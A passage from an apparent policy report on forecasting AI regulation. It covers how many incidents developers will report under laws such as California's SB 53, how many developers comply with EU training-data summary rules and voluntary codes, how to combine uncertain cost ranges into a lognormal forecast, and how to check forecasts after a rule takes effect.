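The voluntary filings under Item 8.01 suggest that the SEC's definition kept its count down. The OpenAI hack similarly shows that SB 53's summary would omit at least one serious event in 2026 even if OpenAI did everything the law required.

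Non-reporting is harder to rule out in California. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Illinois will have better evidence from 2028, because its auditors must assess whether developers substantially comply with the Act. An auditor with access to a developer's internal incident log could compare it with the developer's reports.

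California could estimate the missing reports by comparing two lists. Suppose developers report ten incidents, while whistleblowers and members of the public report six that also meet the definition. Three incidents are on both lists. If the second group found incidents more or less at random, developers had reported half of them, so the ten reports are about half of the total:

**10 × 6 ÷ 3 = 20 incidents**

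Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The method would probably make developers look better than they are, because spectacular incidents are likely to be on both lists and hidden ones on neither. It may also need more incidents than California gets in a year. Only the state could use it, because the published summaries will be anonymous.

The most useful extra figure would be the number of incidents each developer considered and decided not to report. If a developer assessed 90 and filed none, the definition may be narrow or its lawyers may have interpreted it too narrowly. If it assessed none, either it had very few possible incidents or it wasn't looking for them. New York's AI office could ask for this number because it has the power to add reporting requirements.

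Comparisons between companies also need care. Health care accounted for nearly 30 percent of Dutch breach reports in 2016, but the regulator said this did not make the sector the worst offender, Computable reported. Health care organisations often hold sensitive data. Similarly, the AI developer that reports the most incidents may have the best monitoring.

### The cost of filing and the cost of reading

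Writing a report is a small part of a developer's cost. SB 53 asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The Dutch government allowed ten minutes for a breach report, or €8.30, and the SEC allowed nine hours for a filing. But a developer also has to assess incidents that it ends up not reporting. In the example at the start of this section, suppose each assessment takes six hours and each report takes nine:

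| Hours | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing detected incidents | 160 × 6 = 960 | 90 × 6 = 540 |
| Writing reports | 32 × 9 = 288 | 10 × 9 = 90 |
| Total | 1,248 | 630 |

The number of reports is 68 percent lower than forecast, but the developers' work is only 50 percent lower. A forecaster who counted only the hours spent writing reports would have estimated 288 hours, which is far too low, even after predicting about three times the actual number of reports.

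Regulators have a different mix of costs, and much of their spending is fixed because they need a secure system and someone to monitor it even if no reports arrive. The $618,000 a year that California's Office of Emergency Services requested comes to about $19,000 per report with 32 reports, or $62,000 with ten. Multiplying either per-report figure by a new forecast of reports would give the wrong budget.

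The time spent reading reports matters more when there are many of them. If the Dutch regulator had spent 15 minutes on each of 66,000 reports, it would have needed about ten full-time staff. The 5,693 that arrived would have needed less than one. The government had forecast no effect on the national budget, and in 2017 the minister confirmed that the regulator was coping within its existing funds. The budget forecast held up partly because far fewer reports arrived than predicted.

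CISA expected costs of about $1.4 billion for industry and $1.2 billion for the federal government. The government's share works out to about $5,700 per forecast report, including the cost of building systems to receive the reports.

Overlapping state laws will add more to regulators' costs than to developers'. Once all three states' reporting duties apply, a developer may have to report one incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's AI office, and both the emergency agency and the Attorney General in Illinois. The developer can reuse most of the text, but each recipient has to read and assess the report. Anyone who adds up the three states' counts will count that incident three times.

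## Predicting how many developers will comply and how fully

The number of incident reports depends partly on whether developers file them as required, and the same uncertainty affects every other duty. Forecasters use "uptake" to mean three different things: formal compliance, which is doing what the law requires at all, such as publishing a document; quality of compliance, which is how well the document serves its purpose; and joining a voluntary code, which is a separate decision from the other two.

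Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and publishing training-data summaries are separate steps, and a company can take one without the other. IBM signed the code, but researchers could not find the summaries that they believe the AI Act requires for four of its models. Meta refused to sign but has published three summaries.

### What happens when a forecast assumes full compliance

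BIS assumed that every company would answer its notice, and the Commission's 2021 forecast for high-risk AI systems also made no allowance for companies ignoring the law. Assuming full compliance is sensible when working out what a law requires, but it is a poor way to predict what companies will do.

If some companies don't comply, both the cost and the benefit will be lower than forecast. "Society pays less, and it gets less," as Harrington and colleagues put it. The two need not fall by the same proportion, though. Suppose a law would cost 20 developers $2 million each and bring $60 million in benefits, half of them from the five riskiest developers. If those five ignore the law, the cost falls by a quarter and the benefit by half:

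| | Everyone complies | Five riskiest ignore the law |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $40 million | $30 million |
| Benefit | $60 million | $30 million |
| Net benefit | $20 million | $0 |

The clearest older case is OSHA's 1976 standard for coke ovens, which steelmakers use to turn coal into fuel for blast furnaces. OSHA's consultant expected three steel companies to spend about $91 million. A later survey found that they had spent $5 million to $7 million, less than 8 percent of the forecast, largely because they had not fully complied. The survey was done for the Business Roundtable, a lobby group for large companies, which had no obvious reason to understate what regulation cost its members. It covered only those three companies, and nobody has calculated what the whole industry spent.

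Low compliance can also hide an error in the unit cost. Harrington and colleagues note the paradox that underestimating the unit cost can lead to an overestimate of the total, because a rule that proves expensive to follow may drive companies to avoid it. Suppose a forecaster expects 20 developers to spend $1 million each. The work really costs $3 million, and only six developers do it:

**forecast: 20 × $1 million = $20 million**

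**outcome: 6 × $3 million = $18 million**

The forecast total looks only slightly too high, even though the unit cost was three times the estimate and 14 developers broke the law.

Companies sometimes do more than a rule requires. Hospitals spent modestly more on OSHA's ethylene oxide standard than the agency had forecast, mainly because managers worried about long-term health effects and future lawsuits. A developer that fears being sued could similarly run more safety tests than the law demands, so forecasters shouldn't treat the cost of full compliance as the maximum.

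### Take-up forecasts outside AI

Forecasters have made large errors in both directions when predicting how people would respond to public programmes. In 1992, the economist Pickrell examined rail projects in eight US cities and concluded that officials had "grossly" overestimated passenger numbers. He blamed federal transport subsidies that favoured expensive projects such as railways over buses. A city could make a better case for this money by forecasting many passengers.

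In its forecast for vehicle inspections, EPA assumed a national programme covering 56 million vehicles and did not allow for states that would decline to take part. In 1995 Congress stopped the agency from requiring centralised test stations and gave states much more freedom to design their own programmes. By 1999 only four or five states had introduced the test EPA had planned.

Two road charges, by contrast, cut traffic more than planners expected. When Singapore began requiring a special sticker for cars entering its business district in the morning rush hour, planners expected traffic to fall by 25 to 30 percent, but it fell by between a third and a half. In Bergen, Norway, planners expected a toll to cut traffic by 3 percent, and it fell by 6 to 7 percent in the first year. Drivers knew exactly when these charges applied to them, but developers can't always tell exactly when an AI rule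 applies to them.

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when companies decide for themselves whether a law applies. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion have had to commission a yearly audit for race and gender bias and publish the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to job applicants, which the law also requires.

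The 18 employers with audits make up less than 5 percent of the 391, but the compliance rate may be higher. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and an employer that decides its software does neither doesn't have to tell anyone. If half of the 391 employers used covered tools, about 9 percent of those complied, and if only the 18 did, all of them complied. Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance", because a missing audit does not show that an employer broke the law.

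The published audits are probably not typical either. Nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb for the lowest acceptable ratio between groups. An employer with a worse result could stop using the tool, or decide that the law didn't cover it, instead of publishing the audit.

### Training-data summaries in the EU

The best evidence on compliance with an AI law comes from the EU's requirement that developers publish a summary of the data used to train each general-purpose model. Outsiders can check compliance because the summaries must be public. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, a year before the EU's AI Office could enforce it. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market when the requirement took effect.

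Most large developers did not visibly comply at first. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) complained in December that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had released major models without a meaningful summary. OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) describes an exhaustive search that had found five summaries by 12 January. According to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026), the five came from four providers, all with small or open-source models.

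The count rose quickly around the start of enforcement. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported on 7 August that the Dublin-based group had found 39 summaries and believed that 20 more models needed one:

**39 ÷ (39 + 20) = 66 percent**

By early December the lab's running list, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80 summaries and 46 missing ones.

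| Date | Summaries found | Judged missing | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | 5 | not counted | unknown |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 | 66% |
| Early December 2026 | 80 | 46 | 63% |

The number of summaries doubled in four months, but the share hardly changed because the lab also identified more models without one. Part of the increase since January may come from better searching. According to *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, no official registry exists, and the lab's researchers found some summaries almost by accident. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

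The threat of fines probably also accounts for some of the increase. A missing summary can cost a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

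### Why the 66 percent is disputable

The lab can count the summaries it finds, but it has to judge which other models need one. Its December list shows how much that judgement matters:

| Provider | Found | Judged missing | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 | 64% |
| Anthropic | 9 | 6 | 60% |
| Google | 2 | 14 | 13% |
| Meta | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| Chinese companies | 8 | 0 | 100% |
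| IBM | 0 | 4 | 0% |

Google's low share depends partly on what counts as one model. Google publishes single documents for broad groups such as the "Gemini Pro family", while Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models in the same family. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab concedes that one summary might legally be enough if Sol is a modified version of Luna.

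Microsoft's share is high for a different reason. About a dozen of its summaries cover models released before August 2025, including Phi-1 and Phi-2 from 2023, and aren't due until August 2027. The lab doesn't count missing summaries that aren't due yet, so counting the early ones makes compliance look better than it is.

The Chinese figure is the least reliable. In August the lab had found only one summary from a Chinese provider, MiniMax. It has since found summaries from DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent. The lab also named Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Moonshot and Xiaomi as companies with recent models, but none of the five appears in either part of the December list. If they offer general-purpose models in the EU and have not published summaries, the true rate is lower.

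Some small models may not need a summary, because they fall below the Commission's threshold of 10^23 operations. The Italian company Almawave's Velvet 2B 1.5, which the lab lists as missing a summary, appears from its name to have two billion parameters. At that size, it would cross the threshold only if it were trained on more than eight trillion tokens.

Here is how the December rate changes under different assumptions:

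| Assumption | Found | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own lists | 80 | 126 | 63% |
| Leave out 12 older Microsoft models | 68 | 114 | 60% |
| Google's existing documents cover all 14 missing models | 94 | 126 | 75% |
| Five absent Chinese companies each owe four summaries | 80 | 146 | 55% |
| Count providers with at least one summary | 28 | 32 | 88% |

The Google assumption is too generous because the 14 models include a video generator and several models for robots. A range of 55 to 75 percent of models seems fair. The 88 percent figure measures something different, and using it to estimate the cost of writing summaries would give too high a figure.

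Anthropic has published a summary for every listed model from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, but for none of the six earlier ones that the lab thinks need one. A forecaster should therefore put compliance for Anthropic's next model much closer to 100 percent than to 60. Whether the company will document the older models may depend on whether the AI Office asks.

### How good the summaries are

To grade the summaries, Blankvoort and colleagues divided the AI Office's six-page template into eight parts and wrote 242 checks. The transparency grade reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade reflects whether people can find the information and understand it well enough to act on it, for example by enforcing their copyright.

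In August most summaries got a C for transparency and a C- to D for usefulness. The lab had graded 64 by early December:

| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 15 | 11 |
| C | 46 | 26 |
| D or F | 3 | 27 |

The best grades went mostly to small or non-commercial developers, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. All the graded summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+ for usefulness. Large companies have more staff to write a summary, but they also have more lawsuits and competitors to worry about.

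The August post gives examples of what was missing. Most providers state that they used Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, but don't name the version, so nobody can check which pages were in it. No provider had listed the websites its own software collected data from, which the template asks for. Some, including Mistral, did not name that software, although website owners need the name to block it. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content.

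A forecaster can combine the publication rate with the grades. If only summaries with an A or B for usefulness bring the intended benefit, and the ungraded ones are of similar quality, then

**80 ÷ 126 × 11 ÷ 64 = 11 percent**

Formal compliance of 63 percent might therefore deliver about a ninth of the benefit the EU would get from good summaries for every model. That estimate is probably too low, since a C summary is still useful to a reader who had no information before. The grades are also one research group's opinion, and a D does not mean a regulator would find a breach. But a forecast that counted every published summary as a success would clearly overstate the benefit.

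Thorough documentation has not been normal practice in the AI industry. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a study that found that only 44.2 percent of models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, had a model card, the standard document describing a model.

### Who signed the EU code

The Commission published its voluntary code of practice in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signatories get an easier way to show they comply with the AI Act. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

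By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, objected to legal uncertainties and to measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot were not on the list either.

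The number of signatures is a poor measure of uptake. In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 companies as signatories of the code. Eight were later removed and one was added, leaving 21, a quarter fewer. The Commission gave no reason for the removals. None of the eight was a well-known model developer, so the drop probably made little difference to how much of the industry the code covers.

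Of the five developers most likely to have trained models above 10^26 operations, three signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta signed nothing. Uptake in this group was therefore 60 percent for the full code and 80 percent for the safety chapter. Of the 32 providers on the AI Accountability Lab's list, 17 (53 percent) had signed the full code.

Signing seems to be a poor predictor of whether a company will publish its training-data summaries. On the lab's list, 13 of the 17 full signatories had published at least one, while IBM, Almawave, ServiceNow and WRITER had not. All 15 of the other providers had published one, including xAI and Meta. The list omits the five Chinese companies, however, so these figures don't show that refusing to sign makes a company more likely to publish. If none of the five has published a summary, the rate for companies that did not fully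 sign falls to 15 of 20, or 75 percent, almost the same as the full signatories' 76 percent.

Signatures are even less informative when a pledge brings no legal advantage and has no penalty. In September 2026, AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026). In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). A forecaster can expect well-known companies to sign such documents, but should not lower the estimated cost or raise the estimated benefit of a later law on that basis unless the companies have also started doing what they promised.

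### Safety frameworks, promised and required

One earlier pledge allows a comparison between promises and actions. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies that have published one. If all 12 are among the 20 that pledged, 60 percent have kept that promise.

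Twelve of the 20 companies that promised to publish a safety framework did so, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Of the 16 companies other than those four, only eight published one. The remaining eight may have been late or may not have built a model powerful enough to make a framework seem urgent. But a forecaster who looked only at the leading labs would have expected nearly every company to publish.

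California's SB 53 made this voluntary practice mandatory for large developers at the start of 2026. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework before the law took effect. Since at least four of the five leading developers already had some kind of framework, all five will probably publish the document the law requires. Other companies are harder to predict because nobody has published an official list of large developers. An outsider who finds no framework on a company's website can't be sure that the company is required to have one. Outsiders faced the same problem with the employers in New York City.

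California's fines are unlikely to be the main reason to publish. A company that expects a 5 percent chance of a $1 million fine faces an expected penalty of

**5% × $1 million = $50,000**

That expected penalty could be less than the cost of having lawyers review the framework. But a leading lab without a framework would also have to explain itself to journalists, customers and legislators, and it could hardly claim that the law did not apply. In the EU, the same 5% chance of a €300 million fine gives an expected penalty of €15 million.

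The content of the frameworks is much less certain. Singer and colleagues note that California still has to decide how detailed they should be, so there is no settled standard for judging their quality. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised SB 53 for lacking systematic verification, which is a concern in the EU too. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter urging the EU to build its own capacity to check what developers report about their computation and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations.

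### What predicts uptake

Four features seem to make formal compliance more likely: a small number of well-known companies, penalties that regulators can already impose, a clear rule about who is covered, and an existing habit of doing what the law requires.

| Duty or promise | Well-known companies | Penalties in force | Clear coverage | Existing practice | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City hiring audits | Some | Yes, small | No | Little | Between 5% and 100% |
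| EU summaries, January 2026 | Mostly | No | Mostly | Little | None by major developers |
| EU summaries, December 2026 | Mostly | Yes, large | Mostly | Little | 55–75% of models |
| Seoul frameworks | Mostly | No | Yes | Some | 60% |
| SB 53 frameworks, five leading developers | Yes | Yes, small | Yes | Strong | Probably close to 100% |

Five cases are too few to measure how much each feature matters. The two EU rows are the most useful comparison because the duty stayed the same while the AI Office gained the power to impose fines. But developers also had more time to prepare, and journalists began reporting on the missing summaries in March, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that power.

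The EU case also shows that an uptake forecast needs a date. A forecaster who assumed full compliance from August 2025 would have been badly wrong for the first year but much less wrong in the second. Companies' spending on the summaries probably also came after the legal start date.

It usually helps to forecast separately for companies that differ in these features. Suppose a new state law requires safety frameworks from ten developers, five of which already have one. The forecaster expects all five to comply. For the others, the Seoul record suggests about 50 percent without a penalty, and the forecaster raises that to 80 percent because the law has fines:

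**5 × 100% + 5 × 80% = 9 of 10 developers**

The 80 percent is a guess. At 50 percent the total would be 7.5 developers, so a reasonable forecast is seven to ten.

None of the four features predicts quality nearly as well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are as visible as any companies in the industry and face the largest potential fines, yet their summaries got a D+ for usefulness. Developers have a reason to reveal as little about training data as the law allows, and the same will often be true of safety tests that went badly. Unless a law specifies what a document must contain and someone checks it, forecasters should expect most developers to publish something but many of the documents to omit what readers most need.

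## Combining the parts into a range and checking it later

A forecaster who has estimated coverage, unit cost and uptake separately still has to combine them, and each is a range, not a single number. Here is a complete forecast for an invented rule, with invented figures. A state requires developers of the largest models to test each new one for dangerous capabilities. The forecaster is 90 percent sure of each of these ranges:

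- The rule will cover 6 to 25 developers.
- Doing everything it requires will cost each developer $1 million to $9 million a year.
- Between 0.1 and 0.6 of that cost will be both incurred and new.

The last range combines uptake with the baseline. If developers do 80 percent of the required work, and 30 percent of that is work they would not have done without the rule, the share of required work done because of the rule is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

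Two simple ways of combining the ranges give poor results. Multiplying the three low ends and the three high ends gives $0.6 million to $135 million, which is too wide because the three inputs are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction. Multiplying the midpoints gives 15.5 × $5 million × 0.35, or about $27 million, which is too high because, under the assumptions below, the true cost would be lower 87 percent of the time.

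### From three ranges to one

Assume that the inputs are independent and that each is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. A lognormal quantity is always positive and has a long upper tail, which suits costs. Its median is the square root of the low end times the high end. Its spread, the standard deviation of the logarithm, is

**spread = ln(high ÷ low) ÷ 3.29**

The 3.29 is there because 90 percent of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre on either side.

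| Input | 90% range | Median | Spread | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | 6–25 | 12.2 | 0.434 | 13.5 |
| Cost per developer | $1–9 million | $3.0 million | 0.668 | $3.75 million |
| Share incurred and new | 0.1–0.6 | 0.245 | 0.545 | 0.284 |

The medians multiply, and the spreads combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

**median = 12.2 × $3 million × 0.245 ≈ $9 million**

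**spread = √(0.434² + 0.668² + 0.545²) ≈ 0.965**

The mean and the 90 percent range follow from those two numbers:

**mean = $9 million × e^(0.965² ÷ 2) ≈ $14.3 million**

**range = $9 million ÷ 4.89 to $9 million × 4.89 ≈ $1.8 million to $44 million**

The 4.89 is e^(1.645 × 0.965). The mean is well above the median because a cost five times the median raises the average far more than a cost one-fifth of the median lowers it.

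About one time in 200, the lognormal curve gives a share above 1, which is impossible. It also can't represent a rule that saves companies money, although Simpson describes a 1995 congressional study suggesting that two industries may have saved money by complying with workplace safety rules. A forecaster concerned about either problem can use another curve and have a spreadsheet draw thousands of random values, but this would change little here.

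The cost would come out below the $14.3 million mean about 69 percent of the time, so a forecaster who correctly stated the mean would usually seem to have overestimated. Under the 25 percent criterion that Harrington and colleagues used, the mean would count as too high 57 percent of the time, too low 24 percent and accurate 19 percent. Unbiased forecasts would therefore produce more than two apparent overestimates for every underestimate, which is Simpson's point about skewed costs.

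### Which input matters most

To find out where more research would help, the forecaster can vary one input across its range while holding the other two at their medians. The forecaster can also work out how narrow the final range would be if that input were known to equal its median.

| Input varied | Total cost, others at median | 90% range if this input were known |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | $4.4–18 million | $2.2–37 million |
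| Cost per developer | $3.0–27 million | $2.9–28 million |
| Share incurred and new | $3.7–22 million | $2.4–33 million |

Cost per developer accounts for the largest share of the squared spread, nearly half, while the number of developers accounts for only a fifth. A forecaster with a month left would therefore do better to price the tests in detail than to debate which developers are just above the threshold. The opposite could be true for another rule, such as a cheap notification duty with a low compute threshold, where the cost per developer might be well known and the number of developers very uncertain.

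### When the inputs move together

Errors in the inputs are often related, but the calculation so far treats them as independent. If the regulator interprets the invented rule strictly, each developer will need more expensive tests and will already be doing a smaller share of the required work. Cost per developer and the new share would then rise together.

Correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for inputs that are unrelated. Here it applies to the logarithms. The median stays at $9 million in every case, but the mean and the range change:

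| Correlation | Mean | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | $14.3 million | $1.8–44 million |
| 0.5 between cost and new share | $17.2 million | $1.4–58 million |
| 0.5 between every pair | $22.4 million | $1.0–83 million |
| −0.5 between developers and cost | $12.4 million | $2.4–34 million |

A negative correlation narrows the range. This could happen if a high count mostly meant more small developers with one model each, who spend less on testing. But a high count could also bring in newcomers with no test team, for whom nearly all the work is new, which would widen the range again. Few forecasters will have the data to calculate these correlations, but they can at least name the events that would move two inputs at once and show the result for a plausible correlation, as in the table.

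### Mean, median or maximum

The mean is the right figure for adding costs across rules or comparing them with benefits. If a legislature passes ten rules like this one, their medians add up to $90 million but their expected total is $143 million, so a budget based on medians would probably be too small. However, the mean depends heavily on the upper tail, which is the part the forecaster knows least about.

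A median suits a reader who wants a figure that the true cost is equally likely to fall above or below. The single most likely cost is lower, about $3.5 million for this curve. Forecasting the median also balances overestimates and underestimates more evenly. By the 25 percent yardstick, a forecast of $9 million would be too high 38 percent of the time and too low 41 percent of the time.

A maximum is useful for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company could survive the cost or whether a rule would be worthwhile even if it went badly. The forecaster should say how likely the cost is to exceed the maximum. Here the cost has a 5 percent chance of exceeding the $44 million maximum. For a legal threshold, the probability of exceeding it is more useful than a maximum. If the invented rule were federal, its chance of exceeding the Congressional Budget Office's $214 million threshold for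 private-sector mandates would be about one in 2,000, assuming the inputs are independent.

An agency that treats a maximum cost as a mean and compares it with average benefits will reject some rules that are worth having. Adding maximums is worse, because ten separate rules are very unlikely to all reach their maximum costs. The safest summary gives and labels all the figures: a median of $9 million, a mean of $14 million and a 90 percent range of $2 million to $44 million.

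A company can't tell from any of these figures exactly how much to set aside. A developer with no test team should start from the $1 million to $9 million range and assume that nearly all of it will be new spending.

### Using past errors

Forecasters tend to be too sure of their own ranges, so the next step is to compare the range with how far past forecasts missed. They need to choose comparable rules before looking at the errors, or they will tend to pick ones that support the answer they already have. How a rule's costs arise matters more than its subject. A testing duty on a dozen large companies, where most of the cost is staff time, has more in common with an audit requirement than with a rule that makes thousands of factories buy equipment. For forecasts of the number of incident reports, the closest cases are earlier reporting duties, where two forecasts were roughly ten times too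 high.

Nobody has a good collection of rules comparable to evaluation mandates. Simpson's 18 rules are a poor substitute, but they allow a rough check of the range's width. The range for the invented rule runs from the forecast divided by 4.89 to the forecast multiplied by 4.89. A range that wide around the forecast for each of Simpson's rules would have included the later cost in 16 of the 18 cases, or 89 percent, almost exactly the share a 90 percent range should include. However, eight of the 18 cases are parts of one Dutch plan whose forecasts were unusually accurate. The range would have included the later cost in eight of the other ten.

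For those ten rules, the typical error in logarithms (the square root of the average squared error) is about 1.15, compared with the invented forecast's spread of 0.965. Using 1.15 instead gives

**$9 million ÷ 6.6 to $9 million × 6.6 ≈ $1.4 million to $59 million**

The mean rises to about $17 million, but the median stays the same. Ten rules are too few to justify much precision, but there is little reason to be more confident in a forecast for a new kind of rule than the record of older kinds supports.

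Shifting the centre of the range needs a stronger reason. Fraas and colleagues collected six explanations from earlier research for why cost forecasts are wrong, and recorded whether each usually pushes the estimate up or down. The examples on the right apply these explanations to the invented rule.

| Cause | Usual effect on forecast | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious or optimistic assumptions | Either way | Developers supply high estimates of test costs |
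| A long wait before the rule applies | Either way | Prices or other laws change |
| New technology | Mainly too high | Developers share testing software |
| Omitted costs | Mainly too low | Tests delay a release |
| Wrong baseline | Either way | Voluntary testing stops or expands |
| Unexpected compliance | Either way | Developers run weaker tests than expected |

Of the six parts, only new technology and omitted costs usually bias a cost estimate in a known direction, the first making it too high and the second too low. A forecaster who lowers every estimate because "regulators overestimate" is assuming, without saying so, that new technology will matter more than omitted costs.

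A shift might be justified if the forecaster finds that the unit cost was based on every developer building its own tests, and that a free shared set would cut each developer's cost by 20 percent. That lowers the median to $7.2 million and the widened range to about $1.1 million to $48 million. If the original range of $1 million to $9 million already allowed for shared tests, the shift would count the saving twice.

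Fraas and colleagues found that, for nearly 70 percent of the rules they reviewed, companies complied in substantially different ways from those EPA had expected. Forecasters should therefore estimate the cost of at least two ways of complying, such as testing by the developer's own team and testing by an outside firm.

### What to record before the rule applies

Fraas and colleagues recommend planning the later study when the rule is adopted, because a thorough one is difficult without deciding in advance what to measure, how to analyse it and what data to collect. For the invented rule, the forecaster could publish a record like this:

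| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Text | Bill number, date of last amendment, assumptions about later guidance |
| Forecast | Date, the three ranges, correlations, any shift and its cause |
| Coverage | Named developers expected to be covered, with the evidence for each |
| Unit cost | Staff hours, outside fees, computing, and what the figure leaves out |
| Baseline | Tests each developer ran before the rule, and how that was changing |
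| Uptake | Share expected to comply, separate from the share of work that is new |
| Review | Who will do it, when, with what budget and what power to obtain data |

The baseline is the most urgent item to collect, because developers start preparing before a rule applies and a survey in the rule's first month is already too late. The forecaster should ask what each developer tested in the year before the bill appeared, including the number of tasks, runs and tokens, so that a reviewer can later work out the price of the same tests. Developers just below the threshold are also worth surveying, because they give a rough idea of how testing would have changed without the rule. They might, however, copy larger competitors.

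The EU's evaluation of its Noise Directive illustrates the difficulty. The European Court of Auditors describes it in *Ex-post review of EU legislation* (2018), an audit of how the European Commission checks laws after they take effect. The Commission had done no impact assessment for the directive, so the evaluators used data from the directive's first round of noise mapping as their baseline. They also could not easily separate the directive's costs from costs that would have arisen anyway, and tested how much the results changed under several assumptions. The auditors rightly cite this as good practice for handling missing data, but a record from before the directive would have been better.

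Different parts of the forecast also need checking at different times. A regulator can count covered developers and published test results every year at little cost. A survey at the end of the first year would capture set-up costs while people still remember them. Running costs take longer to assess, and the Commission's guidance says an evaluation should normally wait for at least three full years of data. The UK allows five years, which is a long time for a rule with a compute threshold, because the computation in the largest training runs would increase about a thousandfold in that time if it keeps growing fourfold a year.

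### Scoring each part

Suppose a review finds 18 covered developers, an average cost of $2 million and a share of 0.4. The total is $14.4 million, almost exactly the original mean, because the errors in the parts cancel. The reviewer can score each part by its percentile, which is the probability the forecast gave to a lower result.

| | Forecast median | Outcome | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 12.2 | 18 | 81st |
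| Cost per developer | $3.0 million | $2.0 million | 27th |
| Share incurred and new | 0.245 | 0.40 | 82nd |
| Total | $9.0 million | $14.4 million | 69th |

All three inputs are within their 90 percent ranges, so one rule gives no reason to call the forecaster careless.

The share of 0.4 could mean that every developer complied and 40 percent of the work was new, or that only half of the work was done and 80 percent of that half was new. In the second case, the regulator has an enforcement problem that doesn't show up in the cost figures, so the record should list uptake and new work separately.

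A fair test of a forecaster's ranges requires several forecasts. About nine in ten outcomes should fall within their 90 percent ranges. If four or more of ten independent outcomes fall outside, the ranges were almost certainly too narrow, because well-judged ranges would miss that often only about 1 percent of the time. Scoring each part of a forecast produces evidence faster than scoring only the total, because each rule then provides three or four results instead of one. The reviewer's figures also need ranges, because the baseline is still a guess.

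Asking the same questions about every rule makes the results easier to combine. Kopits, McGartland and colleagues describe a common framework for doing this in *Retrospective cost analyses of EPA regulations*. EPA used it to examine why forecasts and later estimates differed for five rules. Simpson found that earlier researchers had not agreed on what counts as a cost.

### Review duties in practice

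Many governments already require some later check. The UK government's *Post-implementation reviews outstanding across government 2015 to 2026* explains that a 2015 act sets out when ministers must include a review clause in secondary legislation, the detailed regulations they make under an act of Parliament. The review is overdue if the department hasn't done it by the regulation's fifth anniversary. Official guidance in the Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC Case Histories* (2019) rightly tells departments to report actual costs and benefits, compare them with the estimates and explain the main differences.

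Departments often miss the deadline for reviews. The committee that scrutinises their assessments said in *RPC publishes league table of departments lagging on regulatory evaluation* (2025) that only 40 percent of reviews were on time in 2021. Local Government Lawyer's *Regulator criticises Government departments for failing to hold post-implementation reviews* reported that 49 of the environment department's 56 reviews were at one point late or not done, and the other seven weren't due yet.

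Public pressure has helped reduce the backlog. The committee started publishing each department's overdue reviews in April 2025, when there were more than 80 in total. There were 47 by December and still 47 the following May, according to *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026). The committee's chair, Gibson (2026), in *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations*, put the number overdue at 40 in November. The environment department has now caught up. The transport department finished seven of its nine overdue reviews in six months, but four more became overdue in the meantime. Departments get a reminder a year before each deadline, so forgetting is unlikely to be the main cause of the delays.

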